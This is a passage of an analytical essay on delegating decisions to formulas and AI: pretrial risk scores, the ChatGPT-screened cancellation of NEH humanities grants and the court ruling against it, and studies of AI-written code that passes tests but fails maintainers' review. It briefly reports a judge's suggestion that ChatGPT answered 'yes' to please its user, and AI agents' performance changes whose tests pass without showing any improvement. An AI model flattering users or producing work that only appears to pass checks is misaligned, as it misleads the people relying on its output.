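| Loan applicants: average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants: share rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

Participants' risk estimates became more accurate in both settings. In the loans setting, participants rated the risk 14 percentage points lower but did not approve more loans. An applicant they thought was 30 per cent likely to default had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the tool and 18.8 per cent with it. In a simulation where the tool changed only the estimates, the rejection rate fell to 14.9 per cent. When the simulation also included the change in how people used those estimates, the rate rose to 23.2 per cent.

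Detention depended more strongly on perceived risk when the tool was used. Each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the tool and by 2.39 with it. On Green and Chen's coefficients, the tool made detention less likely below a perceived risk of about 42 per cent and more likely above it. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, detention became about 6 percentage points less likely, and at 60 per cent about 9 points more likely. Fewer people were detained overall, but this greater weight on risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 points.

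The participants seem not to have noticed any of this. Those who saw the tool expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

The results may have explanations other than a change in priorities. Without the tool, participants probably disagreed more about how risky each defendant was, which makes decisions look less sensitive to the average estimate. If the tool mainly brought their estimates closer together, detention would rise more steeply with the average estimate even if nobody cared more about risk. In the loans setting, participants may have had a rough idea of how many applicants to turn down and kept to it when all the estimates fell. Green and Chen say their data rule out the possibility that the tool made people more confident in their estimates, but this is not quite the same as either of these explanations.

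The experiment is good evidence that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions, but weaker evidence that people stopped caring about liberty or poverty. Its participants were also lay people, who made thirty decisions in about twenty minutes. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases, and that the results of similar earlier experiments matched what judges did in practice.

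### Formulas against expert judgment

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for predicting with formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two methods he compared. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the facts of a case, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, an equation or fixed procedure combines the facts. The dispute is about how to combine the facts, and even mechanical prediction may need people to collect them.

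Formulas did at least as well as experts in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl reviewed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. According to a summary reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts did better in no more than 5 per cent.

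In much of the rest, the two methods did about equally well. The formula is still preferable when they tie, because it costs less than an expert's time and anyone can check how its answer was calculated. It also gives the same answer to the same facts every time, which experts often fail to do.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. In one simulation, releasing people starting with those the algorithm rated lowest-risk cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

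These figures are the strongest case in this field for narrowing decisions to what can be checked. People who worry about the harm of detention have reason to want 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail, and even a third of that reduction would spare many families. Refusing to use the formula because it leaves out the effects on families could leave more families worse off.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with missing outcomes, since nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court. Their main solution relies on the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases:

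1. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court.
2. The strict judge releases 800 people, of whom 112 miss court.
3. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900, and the researchers treat them as jailed.
4. If 45 of those 100 in fact missed court, the remaining 800 include only 90 who did, compared with the strict judge's 112.

The lenient judge released everyone in this comparison, so their outcomes are known. But the comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than a lenient judge would. In the main simulation, the algorithm also releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released people with similar records. They also checked how the results changed if the jailed people were riskier than their records suggested. This check makes the direction of the finding credible, though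 the exact percentages are less certain.

The estimates also assume that an algorithm replaces the judge's ranking of defendants, whereas courts use scores as advice. In the Dane County experiment, a judge received the PSA in a randomly chosen subset of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that following the PSA alone would generally have done worse than the judge. No cases in the experiment were decided by the PSA alone, so the second finding depends on further assumptions. The PSA is also much simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm. Still, a large gain in a simulation does not mean that a particular score will outperform a particular judge.

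Two of the economists on the New York study later helped put such an algorithm into use. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge that the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building one for the city. This gives them some interest in the result, though they published the simulation first.

### Payoffs that the prediction omits

All these comparisons test whether the expert or the formula better predicts the same measurable outcome, such as a relapse or a missed hearing. They can't show how much that outcome should matter compared with something nobody recorded.

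One simple rule is to detain a defendant when p × C is greater than H, where p is the chance that he misses court, C is the harm done by a missed hearing and H is the harm done by detention. Suppose that C is 100 and that a judge has to choose which of two defendants to jail:

| Defendant | p | H | Total expected harm if the judge jails this one and releases the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of two small children | 30% | 40 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
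| Man with no dependents | 25% | 20 | 20 + 30 = 50 |

A formula that ranks defendants by risk would jail the mother. A judge who jails the man instead does less harm overall. But in a study that counted missed hearings, that judge would look like a poor predictor because she released the riskier person.

The formula can still help the judge. If the mother's true chance of missing court were 50 per cent, jailing the man would lead to an expected harm of 70, and jailing the mother would be the better choice after all. A judge who relied on her own guess of 30 per cent would get this wrong despite having the right priorities. So the evidence from Meehl onwards is a good reason to take p from a formula, but it doesn't show what C or H should be.

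Kleinberg and colleagues recognised the problem and called it omitted-payoff bias. A judge may care about things that the algorithm does not predict, so an apparent improvement could be worse by her standards. They tested two such concerns, violent crime and racial inequality. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer both concerns, which are serious, but neither test would detect a judge who released riskier defendants because they had children at home.

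This defence should have limits, because someone who released people by tossing a coin could also claim to have unmeasured reasons. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has developed a test for whether judges' choices could result from accurate predictions combined with some reasonable set of priorities. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call the task hard even for experienced judges. The 20 per cent is a minimum, so the other judges may or may not make such mistakes, but it shows that omitted payoffs can't explain every disagreement between judges and algorithms.

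*Triage Score* (2026) varies the assumed cost of a crime and of imposing cash bail, and estimates for each combination whether human decisions are preferable to decisions guided by the PSA. This is useful when people disagree about those costs because, like the break-even analysis in Circular A-4, it shows how much the answer depends on them without settling their values. A county could then debate which costs are realistic, but using a single cost of cash bail for everybody would still not distinguish the mother from the man.

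New York's legislature directly changed the aims of bail decisions. Yale Scientific describes a law, in force from January 2020, under which people arrested for nonviolent offences went free without bail regardless of their risk. It cites one estimate that the law could reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial by 43 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues projected about the same reduction for their algorithm, but here it comes from the legislature's decision that risk should not count in these cases, with no guarantee about missed hearings. People can reasonably oppose such a law, and New York has since amended it, but they could not use a study of predictive accuracy to find out whether they were right.

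### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl allowed one clear exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick to the 90 per cent, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to appear in the data.

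Similarly, a bail judge may see a record with two recent missed hearings, worth four points on the PSA, for a defendant who was in another county's jail on both dates. That fact plainly makes the prediction wrong, and it has nothing to do with values. Meehl warned, however, that experts far too often think they have found such an exception. In a 1957 paper, he advised overriding a formula when the special circumstance is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

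Researchers can test a judge's overrides by comparing the defendants she releases with those the formula would release at the same overall rate. If she overrides only because she prefers to jail fewer people, the two groups should do about equally well. Her group should do better if she notices relevant facts that the formula misses, and worse if she only imagines such facts. But a judge who overrides out of concern for defendants' children will also seem to do worse, because the test measures only the accuracy of her predictions and so counts these overrides as errors.

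Judges often override risk score recommendations. The Dane County judge went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases, far more often than Meehl's advice would suggest. Green and Chen's survey of earlier research found that experts can sometimes catch a tool's errors in practice. It also found that judges across the country disproportionately override recommendations to release, so many more people stay in jail than reformers had expected. Several of the studies they cite found wider racial disparities after courts introduced scores, partly because judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white ones. These findings weaken the hope that judges' discretion will protect the considerations a score leaves out, because judges in these courts often used it to give risk more weight.

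Incentives may explain part of this. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report her mistake, but if she jails someone who would have come to court, nobody will know. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to reputational cover, since a judge who follows the algorithm can share the blame. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes a San Francisco murder that fits this explanation. The suspect had been released on the tool's recommendation, and the public blamed the tool's makers although the judge was legally accountable.

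A recommendation can push judges towards liberty or towards caution, depending on where its designers set the threshold. Either way, it makes one choice easier to defend than the other. An earlier version of SB10, a California bail bill, would have strengthened this effect by requiring judges to state their reasons when they departed from the risk assessment, but not when they followed it. Such a rule might discourage judges from departing from the assessment because of imagined exceptions, but it would also discourage a judge from acting on a concern that she found hard to put into words.

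More recent evidence from child welfare differs. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A new tool used 460 predictors to score each child from 1 to 20, and the county randomly chose which teams saw the scores. The score predicted whether the child would be living away from home within two years. The chance was less than 5 per cent for children with scores below 9 and 35 per cent for those with a score of 20. Officials partly decide whether a child is removed from home, so the tool was predicting their decisions as well as the danger to the child.

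The transcripts cover 207 reports. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it relied too much on history and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two instances of caseworkers changing a decision because of a high score, and no resistance to the tool on principle.

These caseworkers evidently did not let the score determine their decisions, perhaps because they discussed each case as a team and could see the details of the report. But the tool was new, and habits may change as staff get used to it. Some of the context they trusted may also not have been a good reason to depart from the score, and transcripts alone cannot show whether it was. The transcripts also would not show any influence that the caseworkers did not notice themselves, and Green and Chen's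 participants do not seem to have noticed how the score influenced them.

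## Humanities grants screened by a yes-or-no question to ChatGPT

In March 2025 an American official screened more than a thousand humanities grants by asking ChatGPT a question, without reading the applications. No later event could show whether ChatGPT's answers were right. The Colorado caseworkers, by contrast, discussed each report before acting, and their score predicted an event that anyone could later look up.

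In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued, and officials had to testify under oath and hand over their emails and spreadsheets. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructs what they did. She is scathing about the government, but her account of the procedure relies mostly on its officials' own words and files.

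### Peer review and what replaced it

When Congress created the NEH in 1965, it divided the decision on each grant among several people. In practice, panels of scholars review an application, NEH staff make a recommendation, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chairperson, who makes the final decision. The chairperson must normally hear from the council before deciding on all but small grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs had accepted the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted peer review. He could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in his roughly twenty years at the agency, and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had broken the terms.

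Peer review works only as long as people trust the reviewers. It is not a check in the sense used here, since another panel might well rank the same applications differently.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed, and issued a similar order about "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

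On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to the agency from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body Trump had just set up. Both were in their twenties, and neither had managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted in his deposition that these labels were subjective.

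The two men started from the staff's ratings. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, it also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

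He copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, which turned a graded rating into a yes.

Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The next day Fox sent out most of the cancellations from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The form letter that McMahon reproduces cites the President's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities but does not mention DEI.

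### How many grants

Several totals appear in the court record, and they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on the "Biden Grants" list that Cavanaugh sent to McDonald on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that the government classed as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's final "to cancel" lists |
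| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived |

The 1,057 may include grants that Fox marked as DEI because staff had flagged them, so 91 per cent (1,057 out of 1,162) may not be the share of grants for which ChatGPT answered yes.

Of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, the court counted 1,057 as cancelled for DEI alone, which leaves about 420 that it did not. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also looking for grants that just "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration", so a grant could be cancelled even if ChatGPT answered no. A yes was enough to get a grant cancelled, since Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep.

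### A whaling museum and an anthology

The Whaling Museum & Education Center wanted money to plan an exhibition in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. In its description, the museum promised a "visitor-responsive, inclusive, inquiry-based and impactful" experience. ChatGPT answered yes, because an "inclusive and impactful experience" was in line with DEI principles.

"Inclusive" here probably meant that the exhibition would suit all kinds of visitors. One dictionary definition that McMahon quotes describes DEI as a set of values and policies for treating people fairly and including those who have been excluded. A display about whaling doesn't fit that definition, but Fox had asked whether the project related to DEI "at all", and almost any humanities project does in some way. ChatGPT also said yes to an edition of ancient Roman laws and to the preservation of old Boston Pops concert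 recordings. Its reason for the recordings was that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity.

The second example is less clear-cut. *In the Shadow of the Holocaust* was to be an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and deals with witnessing, memory and resilience.

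By the dictionary definition, the answer should again be no, since a book of stories is not a policy on fair treatment. Fox defined the term more broadly. When asked how he decided what counted as a minority, he said, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender." The anthology qualifies by that standard. But so would grants about Victorian poets, a German theologian and an Italian composer, which were all on the list to keep, so neither definition matches what the government did.

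A peer reviewer would have asked whether the anthology's stories were good, whether the translations were accurate and whether readers could already find them elsewhere. Nobody at DOGE asked these questions, and no one could have answered them from a description of a few sentences.

Two other grants, both for discussion groups about war and military service, come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans, explaining that the grant recognised their contributions, and no for the one for veterans and others in West Texas, explaining that it "focuses on veterans". The programmes also differed in other ways, such as the Texas groups' plan to read war literature, but the explanations suggest that the mention of an ethnic group made the difference.

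### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon decided the case without a trial, on the ground that the evidence left no real dispute about the important facts. She found the cancellations unlawful for three reasons:

- Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and DOGE rather than McDonald had made the decisions.
- The government had breached the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the views it saw in them and for their association with the Biden administration.
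- It had breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to pick grants.

She also noted that the law creating the NEH directs it to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. So DOGE was treating something Congress had asked for as a fault.

The government said it had lawfully carried out the President's orders, ended grants tied to DEI and gender ideology, and reduced spending. It said McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. It argued that the state need not subsidise every form of expression and that a newly elected administration may set its own priorities. It also cited merit and reducing waste as reasons for the cuts.

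The argument about priorities has some force. McMahon accepts that a new administration may prefer other kinds of scholarship in future awards, but she objects to withdrawing existing grants because of the views they were thought to express. The argument about merit is much weaker, because there is no evidence that anyone at DOGE compared the projects' merit.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, those classifications become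 the government's own, so it cannot blame the AI for the result. The ruling does not forbid officials to use AI.

Her suggestion that ChatGPT may have said yes to please its user is more speculative. She bases it on how poor the explanations were, but the words "at all" account for many of them just as well.

The judge left one claim undecided, the one most relevant to narrowing. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that test, American courts ask, among other things, whether an agency failed to consider an important aspect of a problem. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an agency that has the authority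 to decide on a grant may lawfully do so by giving a chatbot a two-sentence summary and asking it a permissible question.

The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government had to withdraw its cancellation letters but did not have to pay the money immediately. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, dated 30 June, mentions no appeal and says the NEH had begun restoring the grants.

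### A check with nothing to check against

Fox's question is worded like a factual check, since it calls for a yes or a no and tells ChatGPT to respond "factually", but "relates at all to DEI" is too vague to be a formal criterion. Unlike the Dean's clerk, who can check a list of students against a list of forbidden pairs, Fox had nothing to compare ChatGPT's answers with, so no answer could be shown to be wrong.

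The officials disagreed about what counted as DEI. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race", but McDonald thought it was not DEI at all. Writing down a definition and having two people independently label fifty grant descriptions would have exposed this problem in an afternoon. The Army paid for a more thorough test of its hamlet ratings in the first year it used them.

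A simple program could have checked some of the prompt's conditions, such as the length of the answer. ChatGPT's answer about a history of plastics in American cities broke two of the prompt's rules, by running to nearly 180 characters and by using the words "This description", but it still went into the spreadsheet.

This was therefore not verifiable delegation. It is harder to say whether it was narrowing, meaning that it dropped considerations nobody had decided were unimportant. It did leave out scholarly merit and what would be lost by stopping work halfway. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had already received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant. Cancelling it saved $10,000 and put at risk a book that the public had mostly paid for. Fox and Cavanaugh looked at how much money was left on each grant, but not at what the money already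 spent would be worth if the work stopped.

DOGE announced in May 2025 that future NEH grants would be "merit-based", and the government did not declare that merit no longer counted. The case fits the definition to that extent.

But Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to cancel grants, whereas the official siting the clinic wanted a good site and lost sight of something that mattered. Fox had drawn up his list of "Craziest Grants" before he met the agency's leaders, and he testified that he used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate. McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate". About 40 grants survived, and the lists included some 420 grants that the court did not attribute to DEI alone, so a better definition or a more careful AI system would probably have changed many of the explanations but far fewer of the outcomes. The officials seem to have used the question mainly to make cuts they already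 wanted. In this respect the case resembles the EPA's decision to stop putting a monetary value on cleaner air.

The yes-or-no column still had some influence of its own, most visibly on McDonald, the head of the NEH, who was trying to save grants. In the part of his email that McMahon quotes, he defends projects by arguing that where the column showed ChatGPT had found no DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He does not argue there that the projects were good history or that peer reviewers had chosen them. He may have thought DOGE would not listen to any other argument.

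## Accepting AI-written code because its tests pass

Programmers can run the code that an AI system writes and see whether it does what they asked, whereas Justin Fox had no way to check ChatGPT's answers. Software is probably where people most often give AI work that they can check, and Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will do especially well there. On many software projects, experienced people also read each change before accepting it, so researchers can compare test results with a person's judgment of the same code.

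### What a test covers

An automated test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. In an example from *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked an AI agent for a function that cuts out part of a text and counts every emoji as one character. One test passes if the function returns "hel" when given the word "hello" and the positions 0 and 3. Others supply an empty text, or a family emoji that a computer stores as several characters. A programmer on the project had written 26 such tests. Anyone can rerun them quickly without knowing who wrote the function.

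Passing the tests shows that the function works in those 26 cases. Maintainers, the people who look after a shared body of code, consider more than that when deciding whether to accept ("merge") a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, drew up criteria with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A change must work correctly and not break existing features. It should also touch only what it needs to, follow the project's conventions and be readable for other programmers. METR also looks at documentation, which is hard to test automatically because it is ordinary prose. A maintainer may also not want a new feature, because somebody has to look after it for years even if few people use it.

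One of the FrontierCode tasks shows why correct behaviour may not be enough. The task was to send every warning message in a C++ project through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning. A test of the current output can't detect this flaw, but the task's criteria treat it as a reason to reject the change.

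### METR's two comparisons

In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the attempts with the developers' tests, which the model never saw, and 38 per cent passed. METR's researchers read 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found that none was ready to merge.

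| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in the attempts that passed as in those that failed, though four attempts are too few to say much more. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took, so the agent had done something useful. The two projects have stricter standards than most software, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the study did not include human-written changes for comparison.

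METR (2026) dealt with the last two weaknesses. Four active maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated changes from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which changes came from people.

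The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so they evidently disagree with one another, or with their projects' past decisions, about a third of the time. METR therefore treats 68 per cent acceptance as a score of 100, and a model that gets 34 per cent of its solutions accepted scores 50. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

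Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were because the change broke something else or did not solve the problem. Better tests could have caught many faults of the second kind, so the gap is not entirely a matter of judgment. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

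METR does not call the gap a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a change after maintainers object. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and that evidence disappeared when it looked only at the models that were the best of their time.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to validate one specific change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 tasks and found this problem in one of them. In this small sample, the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict.

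Neither METR study covers whether a change is wanted, because every task came from a problem the project's developers had already chosen to fix. A maintainer who receives unrequested changes from AI agents has to ask first whether each change is wanted.

### Newer models and better checks

The most recent model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On FrontierCode, the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks in June 2026 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns credit for each criterion it meets, so these scores are not acceptance rates. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, also sells coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the June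 scores are no longer the latest.

In July, Ehrenberg (2026) published new results for Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark judged by a panel of AI models. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a "tasteful" solve rate of 34.7 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models still failed most of these hard tasks when quality counted. But the scores don't separate solutions that failed ordinary tests from solutions that passed and had other faults, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has shrunk.

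FrontierCode is also an attempt to make more of the maintainer's judgment checkable. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair is no evidence of the repair. Another check limits which files a change may touch and how long it may be. An AI model checks readability by comparing the change with the maintainer's written instructions, which is less dependable than running a test. This is the right way to make work checkable, because it improves the check without changing the question. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which no company could do for every change.

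### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the monthly number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues found no sign that developers gamed the target, for example by splitting one change into several. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' preferred estimate is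 that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
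| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew. The company now handled about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. Of these, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number without one rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

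The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company began to let changes through with an AI review and automatic approval. Changes that received comments from a human reviewer remained slow. The slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in output, and more than about 73 hours in 2026.

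### How much flat revert rates prove

If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, the company should have had more trouble once they commented on fewer changes. But reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers did fix bugs more often in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. They also added new features more often, by almost the same amount, which suggests that they were busier rather than that the code was worse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, though this is weak evidence about quality when review has become more lenient.

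*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) shows a similar pattern in open-source projects, following 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Maintainers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the rate of human-written changes, and changes by the agent Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Relative to its size, code from the five agents needed no more later editing than human code.

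This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that AI-written code soon breaks things on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about the qualities that tests leave out. Someone will quickly revert a change that stops customers from paying, but a function that has a confusing name or duplicates another will probably stay and slow every later reader down by a few minutes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability, as well as many defects and incidents. The figures on later editing come closer to measuring maintainability, since programmers may have to rewrite code that is hard to work with. But little editing within 90 days may also mean that nobody has needed to work on that code yet. The open-source figures also cover only changes that maintainers chose to merge, so they can't show what would happen if maintainers stopped exercising judgment.

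### Whether reviewers treat passing tests as enough

An approval without a comment doesn't show what the reviewer looked at. She may have read every line and found nothing to add, or only checked that the tests passed. It is hard to find direct evidence that reviewers have begun to treat passing tests as enough, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence fits the worry that AI-written code is accepted without careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI help in open-source projects received no explicit review before they were closed. Among these, contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. For purely human work, the reverse was true. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable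 AI projects. People other than the author reviewed a steady share of about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

Other findings suggest that reviewers don't scrutinise code less because an AI wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments and spent about 20 per cent longer in review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents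 drew more comments. The larger shift at the company was that people commented on a smaller share of all code.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's main criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the unimproved code, so passing them was no evidence of a speed-up. If maintainers treated passing tests as enough, we would expect them to have favored changes that included tests, but the study found no such association. They may have relied on the project's existing tests instead. This looks more like over-trust than narrowing, because speed is easy to measure and many of these changes came with no sign that anyone had measured it.

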